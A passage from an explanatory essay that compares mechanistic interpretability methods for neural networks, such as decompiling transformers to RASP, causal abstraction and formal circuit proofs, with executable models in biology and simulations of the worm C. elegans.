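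In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to recover a RASP program from a trained transformer. Their version of RASP has three main operations. "Select" scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and "aggregate" averages information from those positions, weighted by the scores. Together, these two operations do what an attention head does. An "element-wise" operation transforms the information at each position separately, as a perceptron does.

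The method has three stages:

1. **Rewriting.** The weights become a program with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the attention heads. The program behaves exactly like the network, on the condition that a fixed linear operation can replace the step that rescales the numbers in each layer. But the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.
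2. **Pruning.** An automatic search removes every part of the program that has little effect on the output. This is a form of ablation. The search removes large groups of routes first, so it never has to write out the full program.
3. **Simplifying.** Where possible, the software replaces the remaining tables of numbers with named operations from a library, such as "look at the previous position" or "keep only the largest value". If nothing in the library fits, a person has to examine what the operation does.

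Huang and colleagues judge the program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answers as the network at every scored position. They require at least 90%. Because this measures agreement with the network rather than correctness, a good program should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first stage would give a program of 16,201,616 lines, but only three lines remained after pruning. The pruned program calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and turns the scores into probabilities. A one-layer network trained on the same task, whose program started with 56 lines, gave an equivalent result.

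Another program copies a list in which no item appears twice. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has written 14, 23. The program labels every item with the one before it. It then looks for the item whose label matches the last one written, here 23, and finds 6, which it writes next. This is what an induction head does, and researchers had already suggested that transformers copy such lists this way. The rule would not be enough for a list with repeats, because 23 might come before two different items.

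The program for nested brackets is especially relevant to the problem of shortcuts. For brackets nested up to four deep, a state machine would have a state for each depth from zero to four. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered from the network counts brackets instead of using such states. It compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, allows another opening bracket if the opening ones are ahead by fewer than four, and allows the string to end if the two shares are equal.

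### Where decompilation worked

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For each task, they tried many designs and kept the network that performed best on the longer strings.

| | Readable program found | No readable program found |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Most frequent character; most frequent bit; the same for three interleaved strings; sorting; counting from one number to another; copying without repeated items; copying without repeated pairs; copying in reverse | Copying with repeats; parity; binary addition |
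| Formal languages | 9 of 17, including brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep | 8 of 17, including brackets nested up to 3 deep |

On the algorithmic tasks, only the networks in the left column still worked on longer strings. The parity network was right 94% of the time on strings of the length it had trained on, but only 63% of the time on the longest ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that networks that have learned a general method often contain a short program, whereas the others rely on something more tangled. They regard their method's failures as findings about those networks rather than defects in the method.

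This is plausible, but the results on formal languages fit it less well. Fourteen of those networks coped with longer strings, but the method found programs for only nine. It failed on the network for brackets nested three deep, which are surely no harder than brackets nested four deep, because no linear operation could replace that network's rescaling step. Huang and colleagues accept that their method may sometimes miss a short program that exists, so a failure doesn't show that a network has no readable program.

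A network can also be hard to rewrite as a short program when its answers are correct. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on short strings but poor on long ones, and tried to find programs that matched them on short strings alone. They succeeded for three, but still could not reduce the method behind the other three's correct answers to a short program.

Whether a program can be recovered also depends on the random starting point of training. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, changing only that starting point. They recovered a program from all ten networks that found the most frequent character, seven of the ten that copied lists without repeats, and only one of the ten that counted. All ten programs for the most frequent character were the same, even though the pruned networks had seven different layouts. Two worms of the same species are much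 more alike than these networks, so a biologist can usually expect a model of one worm to apply to another.

These networks were all tiny, and each had only one task. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to be able to express a whole language model, because the model's training data are so varied. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are some evidence of this.

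### Programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied real language models, but only one kind of component, the attention head. For each word in a text, an attention head divides its attention among the words available to it. The researchers looked for short Python programs that could predict these patterns from the text alone.

They had another language model write the programs. First they recorded a head's attention on some simple children's stories and put the strongest connections into a prompt. The language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights. They ran the function, showed the language model where the function had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

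They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention *A*. If the program's prediction is *Â*, the score is

overlap = Σ min(*A*, *Â*) / Σ max(*A*, *Â*)

where each sum runs over all pairs of words. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one word and 0.2 to another, and the program gives everything to the first. The overlap is (0.8 + 0)/(1 + 0.2), or about 67%.

Finally, Hayes and colleagues tried every program on every head in the same model and kept the best. They report the average overlap for three of the models, but not the share of heads they could approximate.

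| Model | Attention heads | Average overlap of the best programs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 144 | no average given; low for most heads |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% |

The paper's appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. In every model, a substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%. BERT may be harder because its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

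For 96% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, a program written for some other head fitted better than the one the language model wrote for that head. Many heads may do similar things, as Hayes and colleagues suggest, but the result also means that the language model was not very good at explaining the particular head it had been shown. Many of the best programs are simple, and a large share of them mostly attend to the first word of the text.

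The researchers tested the programs by substituting them for heads in the running models, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. When they used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. The models did about as well as before on six sets of multiple-choice questions with 30–40% of their heads replaced.

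Those last figures are less impressive than they sound, because many attention heads can be removed with little harm. Hayes and colleagues found that on the multiple-choice questions, deleting heads was almost as harmless as replacing them with programs, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results are stronger evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion however many heads the researchers replaced, though in TinyLlama they did better only once about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

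The programs also replace only part of each head. They determine which words the head attends to, but the original weights still determine what information it takes from those words and passes on. Someone who read all the programs would therefore still not know what that information is.

### Replacement models

Anthropic's researchers took almost the opposite approach in 2025. Their replacement models make the perceptrons easier to read and leave the attention patterns unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement models to study one of Anthropic's language models.

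*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts the technique to FLUX.1, which generates images from text. The first step is to train an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, for each perceptron. The transcoder receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then label a feature by looking at what activates it, such as cats' eyes.

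To explain what the model does with a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record everything it does.
2. They replace each perceptron with its transcoder, and add a correction equal to the difference between the two outputs.
3. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling at the values they recorded.

With these parts fixed, a feature's input is a sum of contributions that the researchers can calculate. If the input is 5, for example, 3 might come from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from a correction. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the network's input to the feature the researchers want to explain.

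A replacement model runs, so it is closer to an executable model than a diagram is. But matching the original's output doesn't test it, because the corrections guarantee a match on the prompt it was built for, however poor the transcoders are. The important measure is how much of the explanation passes through the corrections, since nobody knows what they represent. The attention patterns come from a recording, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Each new prompt needs its own recording and graph.

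The graphs are also large. In FLUX.1, a graph explains one feature at one place in the image and one step of the generation process. After Mazur and colleagues merged duplicates and pruned the graph, a typical one still had around 400 nodes and some 30,000 connections, compared with 86 rules in the live sequence chart model of the worm's vulva. Researchers therefore group related features by hand and propose a simpler mechanism, which they test by strengthening or weakening the features in the original network.

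Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter for this whole process in language models. Mazur and colleagues give no comparable figure. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested something to test. But they ran ten of their experiments on sets of prompts, and people judged the images without knowing which had been altered. In one experiment, they tried to stop the generator from giving an object its usual colour despite instructions to use another. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and ruined the object less often than changing features that just happened to be active at the same time. So the graphs contain causal information that simpler methods miss, at least in the cases the researchers chose to pursue.

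### Compared with the cell models

| | Who or what writes the rules | What counts as a state | What the model covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of the worm's vulva | Researchers, from published experiments | A cell's fate and the levels of its signals | Six cells making one decision |
| Machines from recurrent networks | A learning algorithm | A group of strings that the network treats alike | Whether a small network accepts a string |
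| RASP programs | Automatic rewriting and pruning | No fixed states, only variables at each position | A small network with one task |
| Programs for attention heads | A language model | No states | Where each head looks |
| Replacement models | Training, followed by grouping by hand | Which features are active | One prompt at a time |

The people who modelled the vulva based each rule on experimental evidence, so they knew what it meant before they ran the program. Researchers who study networks usually get the rules from a computer and then have to work out what they mean. Köksal and colleagues' model of the vulva is an exception because a computer built it, but even that program described cells and signals that biologists had already identified.

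One clear advantage of automatic methods is that they can begin with the weights. Huang and colleagues' first stage produces a program that already matches the network, and the rest of the work is to shorten it. Nobody can do this for a worm, so modellers of cells start with a few rules and add more when the model fails. They may therefore never discover a mechanism that no experiment has hinted at.

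The vulva models leave out nearly all of a cell's chemistry, but the modellers chose what to leave out, and the remaining rules cover the whole decision from the first signal to the final fates. Among neural networks, only the small ones with a single task have similarly complete programs. For language models, researchers have programs for the components that turned out to be easy to describe, and the rest of the model must still run on its original weights.

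## Does a model with the right behaviour show the right mechanism?

A transformer that computes parity by counting gives the same answers as a two-state machine but uses a different mechanism. People who model cells have the same difficulty, because a program can reproduce the results of every experiment through the wrong mechanism.

### A Turing test for models

A modeller with one question about a cell can stop when the model's answer matches the laboratory result, but when to stop modelling a whole organ or animal is less clear. In 2005 David Harel suggested a test based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge questions a person and a computer in separate rooms and tries to tell which is which. As Harel (2012) explains in *Standing on the Shoulders of a Giant*, one room would hold a computer running the model, and the other a laboratory that studies the real organism.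 Experts on the organism would question both, and the model would pass if they couldn't tell them apart. Somebody would have to disguise the response times, because a computer may answer in a split second a question that takes a laboratory months.

Harel expected models to fail eventually, and wanted them to. A model that passes is a theory of the organism, but Harel would treat the verdict as provisional, because biologists will go on to discover things that the model gets wrong. In *Biology as Reactivity*, Harel and two colleagues say they "actually strive for" such failures because they encourage further research. For example, the 2007 model of the worm's vulva got a mutant wrong, which led the researchers to propose a new link between two pathways.

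*Online Game Reveals Something Fishy about Mathematical Models* (R&D World, 2015) describes a similar test of a model of swimming fish, in which more than 1,700 people played an online game where they had to tell simulated fish from real ones. The simulation matched the statistical properties of the real data, but both experts and members of the public could see the difference. A model can therefore match everything its builders measured and still differ from the real system in a way that people easily notice.

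Even a model that passed the test might produce the worm's behaviour by a different mechanism. Silica Magazine objects that the test privileges similarities in behaviour over whatever the simulated worm lacks. Experts who could only watch a worm crawl would learn little about the model's mechanism from a pass. They would be much more likely to catch a wrong mechanism if they could also order a knockout, or have one cell destroyed and the others recorded. Harel put a working laboratory in the second room, so the test would presumably allow such requests.

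### Approximation and abstraction

Every model differs from the real system in some way, so its builders have to decide which differences matter. An approximation keeps its numbers close to the true ones, while an abstraction, such as a model that uses coarse levels instead of exact values, preserves chosen properties of the system.

Suppose a cell divides only if the amount of some protein reaches 1. After event A, the amount rises to 0.98 and falls again, so A never leads to division. An equation that is always within 5% of the truth could put the peak at 1.01 and wrongly predict division. A program with only two levels, "low" for anything below 1 and "high" for the rest, can't distinguish 0.98 from 0.2. But it keeps the protein at "low" after A, so it correctly predicts no division.

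A simpler model often allows everything the real system can do, plus some things the real system can't. If something never happens in such a model, it never happens in the real system either. But when a model checker finds a bad outcome, the modeller still has to check whether the real system could produce it, because the outcome may be one that only the model allows.

*Biology as Reactivity* points out that engineers depend on abstraction. They can design a circuit from logic gates without thinking about voltages. Biologists haven't yet found building blocks that let them explain a cell's behaviour without going back to the chemistry. They also can't prove that a program is an abstraction of a cell, because nobody has a complete description of the cell to compare it with. A neural network's weights are a complete description of it, so such a proof is at least conceivable for networks.

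Most scores for surrogate programs measure how closely a program approximates its network. The decompiled programs, for example, had to match their networks on at least 90% of inputs. A program could pass that test and still break a rule that something must never happen on the other 10%.

### Two programs with the same answers

A model can match a system's output on every input and still have a different mechanism. For example, two programs can compute the parity of three bits, *x*, *y* and *z*, using the operation XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. One program computes *x* XOR *y*, then XORs the result with *z*. The other computes *y* XOR *z*, then XORs the result with *x*.

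| *x*, *y*, *z* | *x* XOR *y* (first program) | *y* XOR *z* (second program) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These programs give the same output for every input, but we can tell them apart by changing their intermediate values. On the input (1, 0, 0), the intermediate value is 1 in the first program and 0 in the second. Suppose we then run each program on (0, 0, 0), but overwrite its intermediate value with the one from the first run. The first program combines 1 with *z* = 0 and outputs 1, while the second combines *x* = 0 with 0 and outputs 0.

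This is an interchange intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines it as fixing part of a system to the value it would have had on a different input. Interpretability researchers often call it activation patching.

Geiger and colleagues use such interventions to say when a network carries out a particular program. A researcher assigns each variable in the program its own group of neurons, with a rule for translating the neurons' activations into the variable's value. The program is then a causal abstraction of the network if interventions have the same effect on both. In symbols,

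*τ*(Run(*L<sub>i</sub>*)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>)

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the network after intervention *i*, and *H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub> is the program after the matching intervention. The function *τ* translates the network's state into the program's. So running the altered network and translating the result gives the same state as running the altered program.

Researchers measure how often the outputs agree, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose a network works like the second parity program, and someone tests the first program on the neurons that hold *y* XOR *z*. Pairing each of the eight inputs to run with each of the eight to copy from gives 64 pairs. The network and the first program agree on 32 of them, which is no better than guessing, although they agree on all eight inputs when nothing is copied.

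Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a small network designed to do this, two neurons handle the first pair, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. One holds *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and the other *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, with negative values replaced by zero. Both are zero when the objects match, and otherwise one is positive. The algorithm's variable "first pair matches" therefore corresponds to whether these two neurons have equal values.

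Trained networks are seldom organised so neatly. When researchers looked for this algorithm in a network that had learned the task, they couldn't find it in any set of neurons, but they found it after rotating the activation space, which means using weighted mixtures of neurons instead of single neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, finds the mixtures by gradient descent.

A trained network may also follow a simple program on all but a few inputs. Strictly speaking, it then implements a more complicated program that includes the exceptions. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler program may still explain more, partly because it lets us describe an exception as a mistake, such as treating two different faces as the same.

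### Many explanations for one network

With the parity programs, it was obvious which value to overwrite. In a trained network, researchers have to find the right neurons as well as the right program. Because they can vary both, several explanations can pass the test.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards single out one explanation. They call this property identifiability, a term borrowed from statistics. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network is small enough for a computer to enumerate the possible circuits.

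They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. On average, they found 536 ways per subnetwork to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543. In a separate search, they started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

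Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 by the first method and 8 by the second. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match by the second method, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

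The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits, so any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue in at least 3,209 ways.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because a working circuit with a harmless extra neuron counts as a second circuit, and the same algorithm in a different part of the network counts as a second explanation. But the two algorithms for XOR are different accounts of what the network does, and both passed perfectly.

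One response is to choose the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. Another response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that assume different basic quantities and make identical predictions. The second response is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything anyone wants to know. But if they disagree about an experiment nobody has tried, such as editing the network, someone who relies on the wrong one will predict the result incorrectly.

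Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may not have the problem to the same degree, but they argue that anyone who believes this should show why it goes away.

### When the mapping does the work

The translation between activations and variables can also be so powerful that it makes a circuit qualify as an algorithm it may not use. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the final answer to the matching task in one step, and separately records whether the first pair matches but never uses that record. Redescribing the circuit's two internal values can make it qualify as the two-step algorithm. But "changing the first comparison" then means replacing the functions of both parts of the circuit, and it is doubtful that the circuit makes its decision in two steps.

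Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Some setting of each layer's activations would produce any given output.
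- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer's activations still identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from them by itself. It can then produce activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Since the mapping has carried out the algorithm, the network itself might have done something else.

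Sutter and colleagues then tried this on networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. A powerful mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. On the task of matching pairs, a mapping to a small untrained network was more than 80% accurate.

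The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, accuracy was low. Researchers can therefore check a mapping by testing it on new inputs, if these are different enough from the training inputs. The same kind of mapping had worked on unseen sentences when the names were familiar. Accuracy for one other algorithm also stayed at about 50% with every mapping the team tried, probably because even their powerful mapping was not powerful enough.

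The most common safeguard is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Under this restriction, the algorithm about the two names matched the Pythia model almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks that repeat sequences do store symbols this way.

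Linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but nothing reads it, so it can't affect the output. The same layer also holds a value for whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

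Suppose the idle neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the other value is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A mapping may treat an equal mixture of the two as one variable. Copying that mixture from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man raises both values by 2. The singular/plural value goes from −1 to 1, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". An experimenter could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, even though it doesn't.

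The researchers found such "parasite features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful explanation has to match the network under intervention, but that a match doesn't prove an explanation faithful. Méloux and colleagues recount an earlier dispute about a similar illusion, in which defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate a model. Someone who only wants to steer the verb could say the same of a parasite feature, but it would still give a false account of how the model chooses verbs when nobody intervenes.

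*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes that a correct match between program and network is already known, and works out which changes to the representation preserve that match.

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they know, such as transformers compiled from RASP programs. To make these more realistic, they train a new transformer to carry out the same computation with weights more like those of an ordinary network. On 16 such cases not used in its training, the method that Tan and colleagues selected typically ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it about 95% of the time. The method can therefore find planted circuits, but nobody knows how closely the circuits in ordinary networks resemble them.

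### The same problem in cells

Biologists meet the identifiability problem most often when they fit equations to data. In the equation for a protein that a cell makes in response to a signal *S*, the amount of protein settles at *aS*/*b*, where *a* is the rate of production and *b* the rate of breakdown. If biologists measure only the final amount, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 fit as well as *a* = 20 and *b* = 10. To tell the two apart, they have to measure the protein as it builds up, which happens ten times faster in the second case.

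Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of biological systems. In every one, the behaviour depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on many others. Even a large amount of ideal data would often leave many individual parameters very uncertain, because a change in one can make up for a change in another. The models could still make precise predictions, so the researchers advised modellers to focus more on predictions than on parameters. Their advice resembles the argument that an explanation of a neural network only needs to be useful.

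Executable models need fewer numbers, but they can still have this problem. Sadot and colleagues modelled two cells in the worm's gonad, one of which becomes the anchor cell. Their model included unmeasured rates for making and breaking down molecules. They checked it against experiments, but they had used many of those experiments to build it. A model with different rates might have passed the same check.

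A model's rules can be as uncertain as its rates. Ping and Tang's search found three distinct strategies that could produce the pattern of the worm's vulva. Köksal and colleagues had a computer build a vulva model from experiments on mutants. To deal with this uncertainty, they also wrote algorithms that look for a second model that fits all the existing experiments but predicts a different result for an experiment nobody has done. If such a model exists, the biologist knows which experiment to do next.

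The same approach would suit networks. If two programs both pass, researchers could search for an intervention for which they predict different results, like the swap that distinguished the parity programs. Trying it on a network would usually be far quicker than breeding a new mutant worm. But the search can't distinguish two explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention, and it doesn't detect parasite features, which respond to interventions just as the false explanation predicts.

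### Circuits with proofs

Most tests of circuits use a sample of inputs, so a circuit may match the network on every input tested and still fail on a very slightly different image. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) offer proofs that cover infinitely many inputs at once and give three kinds of guarantee.

A circuit has **input robustness** if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. To prove this, the researchers put a copy of the circuit beside the network and feed both the same input. A verification program then determines whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. This resembles model checking, except that the inputs vary continuously.

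To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it, usually with zeros or averages, and the result can depend on which replacement they choose. The **patching robustness** guarantee covers every set of values that those activations could have for inputs from the region.

A circuit is **minimal** if it contains nothing unnecessary, but there are several degrees of minimality. A circuit may stop working if any one part is removed, yet keep working if two particular parts are removed together. The strongest guarantee is that no smaller circuit works.

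The researchers compared their circuits with circuits that an otherwise similar method had tested only on sampled inputs. The table gives the results for input robustness.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19% | 13 neurons | 16 neurons | 10 minutes |
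| Small photographs | 47% | 16 filters | 19 filters | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28% | 29 filters | 30 filters | 17 minutes |
| Runway views for taxiing aircraft | 10% | 6 filters | 7 filters | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, by construction, and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which took less than a second to find. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the ordinary circuits held, and finding a proved circuit for the small photographs took about 90 minutes.

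These are small image networks like those used in an annual verification competition, and the proved circuits averaged between 5 and 66 neurons or filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification doesn't yet work on state-of-the-art models. Each guarantee also covers only the region around the chosen images.

A proof of this kind doesn't make the explanation unique. Hadad and colleagues illustrate minimality with a toy network that has six parts and outputs the second of two bits, *x*<sub>2</sub>. One part holds *x*<sub>2</sub> and is a working circuit by itself. Another holds *x*<sub>1</sub> and a third holds *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>, and combining those two with XOR also gives *x*<sub>2</sub>. Neither circuit contains an unnecessary part, and both match the network on every input, but they compute the answer differently. Requiring the smallest circuit would select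 the first, but that preference for simplicity isn't evidence about the mechanism. The guarantees also don't establish what the parts of a circuit mean.

Some of this work comes from people who have studied reactive systems. Guy Katz also wrote the 2020 paper on surrounding a network with scenarios, and he and Shahaf Bassan contributed to the 2023 paper *Formally Explaining Neural Networks Within Reactive Systems*. But the proofs rely on software for verifying neural networks, not on statecharts or live sequence charts. The aim of checking every case instead of a sample carried over from the older field.

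An earlier project used proofs to measure how much an explanation contributes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a list, and proved a minimum accuracy for each. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list, which establishes how well it performs without explaining how it works. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million lists, and the total grows exponentially with the length of the list.

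A shorter proof has to use a fact about the mechanism, such as that the network gives more attention to larger numbers. If the fact is wrong or incomplete, the proof can guarantee only a lower accuracy than the network has. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and over several steps of the calculation these add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

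## Can the method reach a whole organism or a large model?

### The whole-worm challenge

The models of the vulva, the thymus and the pancreas each cover one part of an animal. In 2002, at a British workshop on grand challenges for computing, David Harel proposed modelling a whole animal, the worm *C. elegans*. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells, not counting germ cells, and biologists have traced every cell division that produces them, starting from the fertilised egg. The sequence of divisions is the same in every worm. Biologists have also mapped the connections between the hermaphrodite's 302 neurons.

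Harel's *A Grand Challenge for Computing* (2003) bases the proposal on the premises that engineers already had good languages for reactive systems, that biologists were ready to combine what they had learned by studying the parts of organisms, and that the true complexity of living things comes from their reactivity. The model was to agree with every known fact about the worm and show it developing and behaving in a realistic animation. Users would zoom in from the whole animal to single cells, and in places to molecules. Biologists would enter new findings themselves and try out rival theories about what was still unknown.

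Harel estimated that modeling a whole organism would take many research groups at least ten years. The plan for the first two or three years was to finish the model of the vulva, extend it to the whole egg-laying system, start on the neurons, and link models from different laboratories so that they could run as one.

Harel and colleagues finished their model of the vulva, and some of them later modelled the gonad, but they did not go on to model the whole worm. Two later abstracts for talks, Harel's *On the Full Organism Challenge* (2015) and *More Thoughts on the Whole Organism Challenge*, list the group's models by then of the pancreas, a growing tumour, how rats move their whiskers, and parts of the worm. The whole organism was still the "ultimate long-term" goal. Harel had acknowledged in 2005 that it might never be reached, and *Biology as Reactivity* conceded in 2011 that the idea might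 be "far too vast to be practical". Falling Walls' *How a Reactive Systems Approach May Lead to Full Dynamic Models*, written about a decade after the proposal, estimates that the work would take 10 to 15 years, so the estimate had not come down.

The premise about reactivity also looks weaker now than it did in 2002. Atwell and colleagues had to add physical forces to the model of the gonad, and current worm simulations consist mostly of equations for electric currents and soft bodies.

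### Simulated worms in 2026

These simulations cover the worm's nervous system and movement, not its development. Several are older than Harel's proposal or arose independently of it. The first group listed in a history of the field by OpenWorm, an open-source project that volunteers started in 2011, was in Oregon. Around 1997 it planned to model every neuron and synapse, but it published only parts of the work. From about 2004, a group in Hiroshima built a simulated worm that backs away when something pokes its head. They knew which neurons connect to which but not how strongly, so they used a learning algorithm to set the strengths. The simulated worm behaved correctly, but OpenWorm describes the result as biologically unrealistic.

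People have been far too confident about this goal. The essay *Whole Brain Emulation* reports that David Dalrymple, who ran another worm project from 2011, gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by the start of 2020, but none existed by either date.

As of its February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) simulates 397 of the worm's 959 cells (the 302 neurons and 95 muscle cells). The simulated neurons are all identical, although real ones belong to 128 classes. The muscles pull on a body of about 100,000 particles in a simulated fluid. The simulation has no gut, and its neurons don't yet respond to what happens to the body.

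According to the roadmap, the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of real worms. This is hard to believe as it stands, because the standard run lasts 15 milliseconds, much less than a worm needs for one body wave, and the roadmap also lists the automatic movement-checking software as broken.

The planned tests are much better. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026) requires contributors to write down a prediction before they run anything and to set the pass mark before they see the result. The tests cover single neurons, correlations between pairs of neurons, movement, and the effects of ablations and mutations. For ablations and mutations, the simulation should get the direction of at least 70% of published results right. By its standards, a simulated worm that moves properly but has the wrong electrical behaviour in its cells passes the behavioural test and fails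 the mechanistic one. In February, however, the programs for running these tests still had to be written.

A more basic obstacle is that only about 7 of the 128 classes of neuron have direct recordings detailed enough to test a model against. For the other 121 or so, OpenWorm plans to check that the model doesn't contradict what is known about which genes the neuron expresses. If a neuron doesn't express the gene for a certain calcium channel, for example, its model shouldn't have a large current through that channel. This check would catch gross errors, but many different settings of the model would pass it.

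BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has fewer neurons but models them in more detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model with 136 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments, 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. Unlike OpenWorm's current version, it simulates a closed loop in which what the worm senses affects how it moves, and its movement affects what it senses. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and based the settings of the rest on neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in real worms.

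BAAIWorm's simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, as real worms do, but this is its only behaviour. Removing the connections between neurons disrupted activity across the network and made the worm move forward less well. This check is useful but limited, because almost any network would fail without its connections. The model also has the identifiability problem: an optimiser chose the synapses, and a different set might have fitted equally well.

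No worm simulation in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* includes neuropeptides, molecules that neurons release to influence others without a synapse. The report also notes that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Anyone who wants a model that fits all known facts therefore has to decide which worm to model, or which features all worms share.

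Some people now expect rapid progress. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* argues that today's technology makes this possible, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. They may be right, but Dalrymple's 99.8% is a reason to wait for test results before accepting their predictions.

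### Whole cells

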